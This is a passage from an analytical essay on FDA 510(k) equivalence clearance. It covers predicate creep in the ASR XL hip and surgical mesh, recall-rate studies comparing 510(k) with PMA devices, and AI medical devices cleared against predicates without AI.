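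The organization could measure at least part of this cheaply by giving 200 old applications to a second pair of readers who don't know the original decisions. Suppose the two pairs disagree on whether to fund 40 of them, or 20%. If each application has a right answer, one pair must be wrong in each of those 40 cases, so the two pairs have an average error rate of at least 10%. The true rate could be much higher, since both pairs can make the same mistake. Most organizations don't know even this much about their own decisions, and knowing it might change how they feel about a language model that disagrees with their readers 15% of the time.

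Medicine raises the same issue with higher stakes. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that in 2026 US health officials were considering how to regulate generative AI devices capable of performing a doctor's duties. The obvious baseline for such a device is a doctor. Unlike preamendment devices, doctors have passed examinations and hold licenses. But an examination measures what a doctor knew on a particular day, not how often that doctor misses a diagnosis in a busy clinic, which is the number a comparison of risk would need.

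Comparison with an unmeasured baseline can still be useful. If a hospital is going to keep using an old device anyway, refusing it an equally risky replacement protects nobody. The comparison can also make competition fairer. In 1982 the FDA's commissioner called the 510(k) route "a procompetition mechanism", because a company whose product was already on sale in 1976 should not enjoy a long monopoly just because its rivals had to pass a review that it had escaped. This argument supports treating the two manufacturers alike, but it would apply equally if both their products were dangerous.

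People also tolerate a technology because of its benefits. Internet search, a common baseline for AI models, is accepted largely because it is so useful, even though it can help criminals and people don't know how many crimes it has made possible. An AI model that gave criminals exactly as much help would pose the same risk as search, but it would need comparable benefits before anyone could infer that people should tolerate it too.

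## Predicate creep: how small differences add up

Even if somebody had tested the first device in a chain of clearances and found it safe, the last could still be dangerous. Each device only has to be found equivalent to the one before it, so small differences can build up from one clearance to the next. Critics of the 510(k) route call this buildup predicate creep.

Predicate creep can happen because a reviewer who finds two devices equivalent has found only that the difference between them is too small to detect or too small to matter. Those small differences can add up, so device A may be close to B and B close to C while A is far from C. Similarly, someone adding sugar to coffee one grain at a time can't taste any single grain, but can taste a few thousand. If each device were exactly as safe as the one before it, the last would be as safe as the first, however long the chain.

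The grounds for comparison can also change from one device to the next. Device B might resemble A because both use the same plastic, and C might resemble B because both have the same shape. C could then have neither A's plastic nor A's shape, even though each comparison looked sensible at the time.

### How fast risk can grow

Suppose the first device in a chain fails in 3% of patients within five years, and each new device can be 5% riskier than its predicate without anyone noticing. The second device then fails in 3.15% of patients and the third in about 3.3%. After fourteen steps the risk has grown by a factor of

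1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98

so the device now fails in almost 6% of patients, twice as many as the original. In general, if each step multiplies the risk by 1 + *e*, then *n* steps multiply it by (1 + *e*)ⁿ.

A 5% increase in the failure rate is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 3.15% from one of 3%, at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial would need about 208,000 patients with each device. Nobody is going to run a trial that large for a hip implant. A trial that compared the last device directly with the first would need fewer than 800 patients with each to detect the doubling from 3% to 6%, but the 510(k) route only requires comparing each device with the one before it.

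This calculation pessimistically assumes that every step raises the risk. If each step were equally likely to raise or lower the risk by 5%, the changes would mostly cancel out, and after fourteen steps the risk would usually be within about 20% of where it started. If every step lowered the risk by 5%, fourteen steps would cut it in half. A steady rise in risk therefore needs a cause, and a plausible one is that some qualities of a device become visible much sooner than others. A surgeon can tell at once that a new implant is easier to fit, and its manufacturer knows what it costs to make, but extra wear may take years to show.

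### A hip with 95 ancestors

The best-known case of predicate creep is the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. In this design, a metal ball at the top of the thigh bone turns inside a metal cup fixed in the pelvis. The FDA cleared the implant in July 2008 without a clinical study because metal-on-metal hips were one of the old Class III types it still allowed through the 510(k) route. Nineteen such types remained in December 2012, 22 years after Congress had told the agency to set a schedule for ending this practice.

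*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA documents to trace the implant's ancestors back more than five decades. It found 95 devices, including 52 cups and 15 balls and sleeves (a sleeve joins the ball to the stem in the thigh bone).

The FDA's files show roughly how each of the last few steps looked at the time. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) describes the original ASR cup. The company's later submissions are in a searchable copy of the agency's records, as Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR 300 ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* and *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*.

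| Cleared | Device | Predicates DePuy named |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | ASR: a one-piece metal cup, with balls 39 to 55 mm wide | DePuy's Pinnacle metal cup liners; Wright Medical's Transcend metal joint; DePuy's Ultima balls and sleeves |
| January 2008 | ASR 300: another version of the cup | The 2005 ASR; DePuy's Pinnacle cup; an older coated cup, the Lunceford |
| July 2008 | ASR XL: larger cups, with balls 57 to 63 mm wide | Both earlier ASR cups; the Transcend joint; two kinds of sleeve; two stems |

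In its 2008 submission, DePuy wrote that a modification was "simply being made to add additional cup sizes" and that the device raised no new issues of safety. The step looks small on its own, since the balls came in sizes 2 mm apart and a 57 mm ball is hardly a different product from a 55 mm one. But a 63 mm ball is more than one and a half times as wide as a 39 mm ball, and nobody could say which 2 mm increase makes the hip a new product.

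The ASR XL resembled earlier devices in its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its ball, though the ball was larger. No earlier device had combined all three, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Ardaugh and colleagues called this a split predicate, using the term more loosely than the FDA does. DePuy described the 2005 cup as already having a porous coating and a metal-on-metal joint. Once the FDA had cleared that combination, the company could cite it as a precedent, and by 2008 it had only the extra sizes to explain.

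The chain went back to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Their makers had discontinued all three long before 2008. Ardaugh and colleagues say this was because patients with them were much more likely to need revision, a second operation to repair or replace the implant, though some reports put the McKee-Farrar's long-term survival close to that of the standard hip of its day. DePuy's 2008 list of predicates included none of the three, so a reviewer who read only that list would have seen just modern products.

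The ASR's two metal surfaces wore against each other and shed particles of cobalt and chromium, which could inflame the tissue around the joint. In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL hips needed revision surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip implants combined. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010. By then about 93,000 people had received some version of the ASR, according to *Living with a recalled implant*, a study of patients' experiences.

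The 13% rate reflects the ASR design in general more than the larger sizes cleared in 2008, because a five-year rate published in 2010 has to come largely from hips implanted by about 2005. *Framing the failure of medical implants* notes that the Australian registry had already reported high revision rates for the ASR in 2007, before the larger sizes were cleared. But those rates didn't weaken DePuy's case for equivalence, which relied on the new cups being similar to the old ones in design, materials and use.

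Nobody measured the revision rate at each step between the original hips and the ASR XL, so nobody knows whether small changes gradually raised it to a dangerous level, as the usual account has it, or whether it jumped with one design or was high all along. If the rate rose 5% at each step, a fourfold increase would take about 29 steps. If the three original hips were as bad as Ardaugh and colleagues say, no increase might have been needed, since accurate copies of them would have been just as bad. The chain may have done most of its damage by putting so many respectable-looking products between the ASR XL and its failed predecessors that nobody thought about those predecessors.

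### From hernias to the pelvic floor

Surgical mesh is a sheet that surgeons use to support weak tissue. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the predicates of all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, going back as far as the records allowed. Among the 74 meshes whose files named a predicate, a typical mesh cited a single device but had 33 ancestors in all, over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors.

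Of the 74 devices, 52 could be traced back to a preamendment mesh, although only one cited such a mesh directly. The others could be traced back only to devices with no predicate named in their files. Two meshes sold before 1976, Mersilene and Prolene, had 183 and 120 descendants. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and Zargar and Carr found no clinical data in the public files for any of them.

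Seven steps of 5% would raise the risk by 41%, and seven steps of 10% would nearly double it. But many of the meshes also had a much shorter route back. Zargar and Carr traced 9 of them to a preamendment mesh in two generations and another 19 in three. Three steps of 5% would add only 16%. If the products along those short routes became much more dangerous, one or two big changes were probably the cause.

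Pelvic meshes went through big changes. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) traced 61 devices back to Mersilene, a polyester mesh that surgeons had used for hernias since 1954, and Boston Scientific's ProteGen, a mesh sling cleared in 1996 that supports the bladder in women with incontinence. According to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, ProteGen's own predicate was Mersilene, which nobody had tested in the pelvic floor.

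The later meshes differed even more from the original sheet for repairing the abdominal wall. A series of equivalence findings had led to a different plastic, used in a different part of the body for a different condition. Many of the later meshes were for pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder, womb or bowel drops and presses on the vagina, and surgeons inserted them through the vagina to hold up its walls. CTV News' *Inadequate surgical mesh regulation put women at risk* reports that ProteGen was polyester, while newer vaginal meshes are typically polypropylene. *Transvaginal mesh failure* (Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues, 2017) adds that the meshes on sale differ in weave, pore size, coating and area.

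In 1999 a study of 34 women with the ProteGen sling found that it had eroded through the vaginal wall in half of them, and Boston Scientific voluntarily recalled 20,000 devices, according to *Trans vaginal mesh. Part 1* (Heneghan and Jefferson, 2023). The study was small, and it would overstate the problem if it mostly included women who came back with complaints. The FDA kept clearing meshes that cited ProteGen, which the rules allowed because the recall was voluntary. Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues searched the FDA's records for the sling's clearance number and found 22 associated clearances.

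They found no clinical trial evidence in the submissions for any of the 61 devices. Where they could match a mesh to its first published randomized trial, the trial came out a median of 5 years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after. (Heneghan was at the time an expert witness in a lawsuit over a medical device, as the paper discloses.)

The FDA warned about transvaginal mesh in 2008 and again in 2011, when it said serious complications such as erosion, infection and perforated organs were not rare. In 2012 it sent manufacturers 119 orders to study their vaginal meshes. In 79 cases the manufacturer stopped selling the mesh, and in 26 it changed the label so that the order no longer applied. By March 2017 only seven studies were recruiting patients and none had reported results. The orders got many products off the market, but they produced very little of the evidence the predicate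 chain had lacked from the start. More than 100,000 lawsuits were under way by the end of 2017.

In January 2016 the FDA moved transvaginal mesh for prolapse into Class III, so manufacturers needed premarket approval. The change covered only two of the 37 groups of surgical mesh, and the rest stayed on the 510(k) route.

Zargar and Carr also found that 12 of their 74 recent meshes (16%) descended from at least one of three meshes recalled for flaws in design or materials. That figure is probably too low, because they do not count ProteGen among the recalled devices, perhaps because its recall was so old. Their data include a Boston Scientific product with the same clearance number and 103 descendants. But a device descended from a recalled mesh doesn't necessarily have the same flaw, and Zargar and Carr accept that it is hard to tell how often flaws are inherited.

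### In defense of long chains

A rule that lets small differences through also lets small improvements through, so a withdrawn product such as ProteGen can, with the right change, lead to a useful one. One device in the ProteGen chain is a tension-free vaginal tape that the FDA cleared in 1998, an early form of what surgeons now call a mid-urethral sling. Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, who criticize the 510(k) route, still say the evidence suggests that these slings are safe and effective. A later review, *Reconstructive Surgery of the Female Genital, Urethral, and Anal Tract*, reports that more than 80% of patients were cured or better in studies that followed them for over ten years, although the mesh became exposed in 5 to 10%.

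GAO estimated that about 85% of the submissions in its study involved no new technology. If a company had to run a five-year trial before selling a slightly larger cup, it would often decide not to sell it, and patients who needed that size would go without. In a Science Media Centre comment on the mesh research, an expert says that long trials are expensive and could delay effective new devices, but adds that new devices are not always better.

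These are good arguments for letting most individual changes through without a trial. They give little support to the chain as a whole, because a device's place in the chain doesn't show whether it is good or bad. The tape and the prolapse meshes reached the market by the same reasoning, and it took trials and long experience to find out that the tape was much better.

Experience can correct the chain if doctors notice that a device has turned out badly and manufacturers stop copying it, but the news has to arrive before the next generation of devices does. With mesh it often didn't. The predicates in Zargar and Carr's study had been on the market for an average of 4.5 years when the FDA cleared the devices that cited them. The first randomized trials of vaginal mesh typically appeared after 5 years. The two studies cover different sets of meshes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests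 that a typical mesh became a predicate at about the time its first randomized trial was due.

### Choosing better predicates

One proposed remedy is to discourage manufacturers from citing very old devices. In November 2018 the FDA announced that nearly 20% of 510(k) clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old, and that it was considering publishing the names of devices cleared this way. It hoped publicity would push manufacturers toward newer predicates with more modern safety features, and did not propose banning older ones.

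An age limit on predicates might do some good where technology has improved and the old version is plainly worse, but it looks misguided as a cure for predicate creep. Mesh manufacturers already cited predicates that were 4.5 years old on average. Of the seven devices DePuy named for the ASR XL, only one, a set of sleeves cleared in January 1997, was more than ten years old. An age limit could even make creep worse. A manufacturer that can't compare its product with the 1976 original has to compare it with a recent descendant. This adds steps between the new device and the original, and makes it less likely that anyone will compare the two directly, which could reveal a doubling of risk.

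In September 2023 the FDA tried a different approach in a draft, FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*. Lockwood, in *FDA new guidance for predicate devices*, lists its four recommendations. A manufacturer should prefer a predicate that:

- reached the market on the basis of well-established test methods
- meets or exceeds the expected level of safety and performance
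- has no known safety problems from its design or the way people use it
- has had no recall related to its design.

The advice isn't binding, even in final form, so a manufacturer could still legally cite a worse predicate. But BioWorld predicted that the industry might see it as little more than an attempt to limit which devices a company can cite.

The recommendations would have caught some of the failures described above. ProteGen would have failed the last one as a predicate from 1999 onward. The ASR is a harder case, because DePuy had not yet recalled it when it served as the predicate for the ASR XL. To catch it, someone would have had to connect the Australian registry's figures with the third recommendation. All four recommendations also test only the immediate predicate, so a device could pass them and still descend from a recalled device two generations back. The recalled meshes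 in Zargar and Carr's study were on average three generations back.

They suggest that the FDA publish the full family tree of every device, so that anyone could check its ancestry in minutes. The agency now lists only the immediate predicates, and researchers have to find the rest in individual files. Ardaugh and colleagues also supported an official registry of withdrawn devices, with the reason for each withdrawal. Either measure would be cheap compared with a trial and would not require Congress to abandon equivalence.

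The 2023 draft advice on predicates is very likely still a draft, more than three years after the FDA published it. McDermott Will & Emery's *CDRH Looks Ahead With FY 2025 Proposed Guidance Agenda* listed the final version among the documents the FDA had "under construction". A year later, FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed it, along with two companion drafts about clinical data and implants, among the documents the agency intends to develop rather than those it plans to publish during the year. The top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, include guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

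### A fixed standard

The most direct remedy for drift is to compare every device with a fixed standard instead of with the device before it. If every device has to come within 5% of the same failure rate, the fourteenth can exceed that rate by at most 5%, rather than 98%.

The FDA has done this on a small scale. Its Safety and Performance Based Pathway, set up in 2019, lets manufacturers of certain familiar devices, such as urinary catheters and bone screws, show that a new device meets performance criteria published by the agency instead of testing it side by side with a predicate. The pathway is still a form of 510(k) clearance, and the manufacturer must still name a predicate to show that the intended use is the same and that the technology raises no different questions of safety, but the predicate's performance is no longer the standard. Medtech Insight's *Priority Lane* reported in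 October 2020 that the FDA planned to put the pathway into practice the following year.

Fixed criteria suit products that people understand well enough to say in advance what good performance is, which limits how far they can replace comparison. In guidance issued in 1999, for example, the FDA asked manufacturers of a new surgical mesh to report its strength when pulled and the pressure at which it burst, but didn't require tests of how it held up under repeated strain. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* points out that little was then known about the mechanics of the pelvic floor, or about what a good mesh for it would be like. A mesh could have passed both tests and still have been wrong for the pelvic floor, which moves every time a person coughs.

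## What recalls show about devices cleared by equivalence

The ASR hip and the vaginal meshes are well known because they failed, and a few failures can't show how a system that clears more than 3,000 devices a year usually performs. To find out, researchers have mostly counted recalls.

### Most recalls, but also most devices

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, looked at the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious harm or death, and checked how each device had reached the market. Eighty (71%) had come through 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) had come through PMA, and 8 (7%) had been exempt from review. They concluded that the regulatory process needed reform.

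This argument leaves out how many devices go through each pathway. About 98% of reviewed devices come through 510(k), so if every device had the same chance of a recall, 510(k) devices would make up about 98% of the recalls of reviewed devices. Here they made up 80 out of 101, or 79%. PMA devices made up a far larger share of the recalls than of the reviewed devices.

The study shows that serious recalls are not confined to devices the FDA considers high-risk. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, reports that only 13 of the 80 recalled devices that had been cleared were in Class III. The review also reports that Zuckerman and colleagues thought PMA might have exposed some of the dangers sooner, although the trials might have been too small to reveal them.

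### Recalls per device

In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) tracked recalls through the end of 2019 for every device that the FDA cleared through 510(k) or originally approved through PMA from 2008 to 2017. Because they included devices that were never recalled, they could calculate recall rates. They expected the rate to be higher for 510(k) devices, but it was lower.

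| | 510(k) clearance | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Any recall by the end of 2019 | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Class I recall by the end of 2019 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Allowing for time on the market, the rate of first recalls was 2.74 times as high for PMA devices as for devices cleared by equivalence. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 2.19 to 3.44. For Class I recalls, the ratio was 7.30 (4.39 to 12.13).

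This doesn't mean that PMA makes devices dangerous. PMA devices are riskier to begin with, and the FDA more often requires studies of them after approval. The main weakness of the comparison is that it uses two different groups of products, when the question is how two kinds of review would affect the same product.

An earlier count by Day and colleagues had found the opposite. According to *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*, they took the 20 companies responsible for most recalls and divided those companies' recalls from 2002 to 2012 by the number of devices the companies had brought to market since 1992. The resulting recall rates were 17.8% for 510(k) devices and 1.6% for PMA devices.

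Much of the disagreement probably comes from what counts as a device. A company that changes a PMA device can file a supplement to the original approval, whereas a significant change to a 510(k) device needs a new clearance. Dubin and colleagues counted only original approvals, which averaged 31 a year. Day and colleagues counted 19,139 PMA approvals in 21 years. They must have included supplements, because 31 original approvals a year would total only about 650. Dividing the 20 companies' 121 PMA recalls by 650 instead of the 7,789 approvals in the study raises the rate from 1.6% to about 19%, slightly above the 510(k) rate.

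Counting PMA supplements as separate devices isn't quite fair, and neither is leaving them out. If they are left out, a single PMA device collects the recalls of all its later versions, while each major new version of a 510(k) device counts separately. If they are counted, the denominator includes changes as small as a new label. Supplements can also add up much as clearances do. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (2023) examined 373 devices approved through PMA from 2008 to 2019, which had 10,766 supplements, or about 29 each. Devices with more supplements were more likely to have a recall, so the stricter route may also have a form of creep.

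Direct evidence about a device also leaves many problems undiscovered. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 devices approved through PMA from 2014 to 2023. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that by July 2025, 35.2% of them had had a serious recall and 10.4% a Class I recall. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, but the main trials had typically lasted six to nine months.

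Better trials seemed to make Class I recalls less likely. These recalls affected 33.3% of the devices whose main trial had no control group, and 6.3% of those whose main trial had a control group treated at the same time. Most other features of the devices and their trials did little to predict recalls. The sample contained only PMA devices, so it can't show whether 510(k) review would have missed more problems.

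### When the predicate has a recall

Comparing 510(k) devices with one another avoids the problem of different routes to market. Two papers published in *JAMA* in January 2023 did this.

Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied all 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall from 2017 to 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these, and 56 of the 127 (44.1%) had cited a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 newer ones, and for 50 of the 104, at least one of those newer devices had a Class I recall. Devices cleared on the basis of a predicate with a Class I recall had 6.40 times the risk of a Class I recall compared with matched controls (3.59 to 11.40).

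That is a large effect, but the timing makes it harder to interpret. Only about a quarter of the predicates' recalls came before the FDA cleared the newer device, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. A rule against citing recalled devices would not have affected the rest. Eric Henry, a regulatory adviser at a law firm, said in Schmitt's *Expert* (2023) that nobody can know at the time of a submission whether its predicate will be recalled later. He added that a change made after clearance can cause a recall, and that companies often fix the problem. He also argued that a predicate counts as safe and effective because it is on the market, but this assumes what the Institute of Medicine denied.

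The ratio may also be too high as a measure of inherited danger. When a company finds a defect, it sometimes also recalls other products that may share the defect, so one fault can lead to recalls of both the predicate and its descendant. People probably also inspect a device more closely after its predicate has been recalled.

The FDA replied that there had been fewer than 150 such recalls in five years, against more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the pathway, according to Herper (2023), in *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*. That works out at about 0.1%, but it divides five years of recalls by decades of clearances. The estimate from Dubin and colleagues, 0.9% within nine years, is a better guide. If a recalled predicate multiplied that by 6.4, the risk would be about 6%, so the great majority of such devices would still escape a Class I recall.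 (This is only a rough illustration, since the matched controls may not have had average risk.)

The second paper, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023), covers 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018, many more than the first. Of these, 4,007 (11.4%) had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. On average, a device cited 2.6 predicates, the newest 3.6 years old and the oldest 7.4. The table gives the differences in the probability of a recall. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies from one device to another.

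| Feature of the submission | Difference in recall probability, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates with three or more ongoing recalls, compared with none | +9.31 | 2.84 to 15.77 |
| One standard deviation more predicates | +1.25 | 0.62 to 1.87 |
| Newest predicate one standard deviation older | −0.78 | −1.29 to −0.30 |

The first result, though the most striking, concerns only 0.8% of the devices, or about 280. If roughly a fifth of those had a recall, they would account for fewer than 60 of the 4,007. Refusing all 280 would then have prevented about 1.5% of the recalls. Kadakia and colleagues' 44.1% is much higher partly because it includes predicate recalls from any time, even after the newer device was on sale.

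The second result may reflect the number of products in each submission. Maisel (2011), in *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*, an analysis for the Institute of Medicine, had already found a similar pattern in clearances from 2004 to 2009. He pointed out that many submissions with several predicates also contain several products, such as a set of diagnostic tests. More products mean more chances of a recall, even if combining predicates does no harm.

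The third result raises doubts about the FDA's 2018 idea of pushing manufacturers toward newer predicates. Devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls, and Maisel also found that recalled devices tended to have younger predicates. There has been less time for a young predicate's faults to be discovered. But fields that change quickly also tend to have young predicates, and those fields may have more recalls for other reasons.

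Both patterns depend on identifying the predicates correctly, which is hard. The FDA's downloadable files don't list them, so Everhart and colleagues used an algorithm to find them in the text of the submissions. A letter to *JAMA*, *Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k) Clearance* (2023), pointed out that the study relied on software that searches for device numbers. Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles explain in *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* that some summaries are hard for software to read, some name the predicate but give no number, some have a digit missing, and some don't identify a predicate at all. Random mistakes would mostly make the patterns harder to detect. But if older documents are harder to read, the mistakes would not be random and could distort the findings about age.

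Zhalechian and colleagues filled many of the gaps by hand for their study of devices cleared from 2008 to 2020, which covered recalls to the end of 2021. They again found more recalls among devices with newer predicates and among those whose predicates had recent recalls, so extraction errors probably don't explain the main findings. But once they controlled for how recent the recalls were and how many were Class II, the number of Class I recalls made no detectable difference.

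They also did not find more recalls among devices that were less like their predicates. They measured likeness by whether the two devices shared a medical specialty and an FDA product code. This measure is crude, because two hip implants with the same code can wear very differently, but the result does not support the idea that loose comparisons cause many recalls.

### What counts as a recall

The reasons for recalls range from missing labels to deadly defects. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that 11.1% of the 48,376 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 had been recalled. The rate was 6.2% for plastic surgery devices and 11.4% for all others, a ratio of 0.54 (0.47 to 0.62), though this comparison did not adjust for time on the market. Within plastic surgery, the rate ranged from 4.1% for lasers and similar equipment to 14.6% for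 implants, though there were only 41 implants.

One laser recall involved two machines without a required danger symbol. Another recall covered 287,892 sutures because of holes in the packaging, and a third involved more than 4 million tissue expanders with a textured surface linked to a rare lymphoma. In a study that measures only whether a device has been recalled, all three have the same weight.

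Many recalls also have little to do with the comparison the FDA made. In Maisel's analysis, 28.4% came from device design and 28.8% from manufacturing errors. Comparing a device with its predicate won't prevent a manufacturing error two years later. PMA might prevent slightly more of these errors, since it includes inspections.

Counting only Class I recalls leaves out some of the worst cases. The ASR hip had a Class II recall, so a study like Kadakia and colleagues' would exclude it. Yet Dubin and colleagues judge that the hip did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler that the FDA cleared in the same year and that later had a Class I recall. Some harmful products never have a formal recall at all. Essure, a permanent birth-control implant, had raised major safety concerns, but Bayer withdrew it without a formal recall.

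Recalls also depend on somebody looking for problems. GAO counted 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and manufacturers had identified the problem in 96% of them. The FDA ordered none of them and has not ordered a recall since 1992. In 2023 an FDA inspector discovered that a warming blanket for hypothermia patients had overheated and burned people, and that its manufacturer had not filed the legally required reports of the burns. The company began a recall in December 2024. If the inspector had not visited, these studies might well have counted the blanket as a device with no recall. A company that monitors its products carefully may have more recalls than a careless competitor whose products are worse.

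The Institute of Medicine itself cited recall figures in 2011, but cautioned that they have several shortcomings as an indicator of safety and effectiveness.

### Risk that runs in families

Recall data give no good reason to think that 510(k) devices are more dangerous than PMA devices, or that PMA would have prevented most 510(k) recalls. The data also don't show that equivalence review works well. A fairer test would compare injuries, repeat operations and recalls for one type of device before and after the FDA moved it from one route to the other.

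The best-supported finding is that devices are more likely to be recalled if their predicates were. This partly supports the argument from comparison, because there would be little point in comparing a device with its predicate if the predicate's record had no bearing on it. But a device can inherit a fault as easily as a good design. Extra scrutiny for devices whose predicates have three or more ongoing recalls would take few resources, since Everhart and colleagues' sample contained only about 18 such devices a year, but it would leave nearly all recalls unaffected.

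Predicate creep is harder to find in these data. Kadakia and colleagues looked at one generation of predicates back and one generation of devices forward, while the typical mesh had about seven generations behind it. A recall also shows only that somebody found a problem serious enough to act on, and a small rise in the failure rate is seldom that serious. Measuring this drift would require failure rates for every device in a chain, like those joint registries collect for hip implants.

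## AI medical devices cleared against non-AI predecessors

A device that uses AI may differ from its predicate much more than the ASR hip differed from earlier hips, because the predicate may contain no AI.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries as of its September 4, 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Only 42 date from before 2016, and 335 date from 2025. About three-quarters are for radiology. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it largely by searching for AI terms in the public summaries of its decisions.

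About 96% of AI medical devices came through 510(k) clearance. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reported 1,195 out of 1,247 in July 2025, and Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) reported 84 out of 86 in the second quarter of 2026, with the other two going through De Novo. The 510(k) share is about 98% among all devices the FDA reviews, so AI developers find a predicate almost as easily as other device makers do.

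### Predicates without AI

The FDA can find an AI program equivalent to a program without AI if both have the same intended use, such as helping radiologists interpret breast images. The FDA then treats the AI as a difference in technology, which is allowed within limits under the equivalence test.

AI medical devices are often cleared by comparison with devices that have no AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third came directly from a device without AI. Some had an AI ancestor further back, the oldest dating from 2001 in radiology and blood testing and from 2008 among heart devices. The AI's task also changed frequently along the chain, especially in radiology, and the paper describes these changes as a safety concern.

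*Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, a law review article (Kim, 2026), gives the example of WRDensity, a Whiterabbit.ai product that uses AI to assess tissue density in breast images, because dense tissue can hide tumors. The FDA cleared it in 2020. Its chain of predecessors goes back to 1991, where the FDA's records of the chain end. Some of those predecessors are on the FDA's AI list and others are not.

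A hypothetical chain of four programs shows how a device's task can change while its purpose seems to stay the same. The first program displays breast images on a screen. The second lets a radiologist trace the dense tissue with a mouse and calculates its area. The third traces the tissue automatically by marking everything brighter than a fixed level. The fourth is a model trained on 50,000 images that reports only whether the breast is dense. All four process breast images for radiologists, and each is a modest improvement on the one before. But the only safety question about the first program is whether it displays the image accurately, while patients depend on the fourth to assess density correctly, even in women who look nothing like those in its training images. The radiologist who traced the tissue was also a safeguard, much like the interlocks on the older Therac machines, and that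 safeguard was lost along the chain without anyone deciding to remove it.

Some AI devices have better-examined predecessors. Medical image analyzers, which include programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan, were in Class III until January 2020, when the FDA (2020) moved them to Class II and so to the 510(k) route. A newer analyzer can therefore trace its clearance back to a product that passed a direct assessment, although reviewers may learn little from that assessment about a model that works in a completely different way.

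### Recalls of AI devices

Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by 2024. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarizes their results, which appeared in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

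Sixty of the 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled. Several studies found a higher rate, roughly 11%, for 510(k) devices in general, but the AI devices were much newer. Going by the dates on the FDA's list, about half of those authorized by August 2024 had been on the market for less than three years, so many of their faults had probably not been discovered.

The 43% is also high partly because most of the devices are recent and haven't had time for late recalls. A rough estimate from the yearly totals on the FDA's list is that between a quarter and a third of recalls would have fallen in the first year if they happened at a constant rate throughout a device's life. The actual share is clearly higher, so AI devices do seem to have extra trouble early on, but less than one would infer from the 43% alone.

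The study concluded that the recalls mostly involved products without clinical validation, and that 510(k) review may overlook early failures of AI. Dai said that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. That is worrying, but trials are also rare among AI devices that were not recalled. Kim cites a count by Joshi and colleagues (2024) in which only 3% of AI devices came with a disclosed clinical trial. Blaming the recalls on the lack of trials would require evidence that devices without trials were recalled at a higher rate. The causes of the recalls are more suggestive of a link, since a good clinical test should reveal wrong diagnoses.

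It is also unclear how many of these recalls were related to AI. The FDA's list includes scanners and other machines that use AI for only some of their functions. RAPS (2025) reports on another study, which covered 903 listed devices. Of these, 664 were software only and the rest were physical devices containing AI. A hardware fault can cause a scanner to give a false measurement. The study of predicate networks found only a few recalls that might have affected the AI itself.

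### Kim's case against equivalence for learned models

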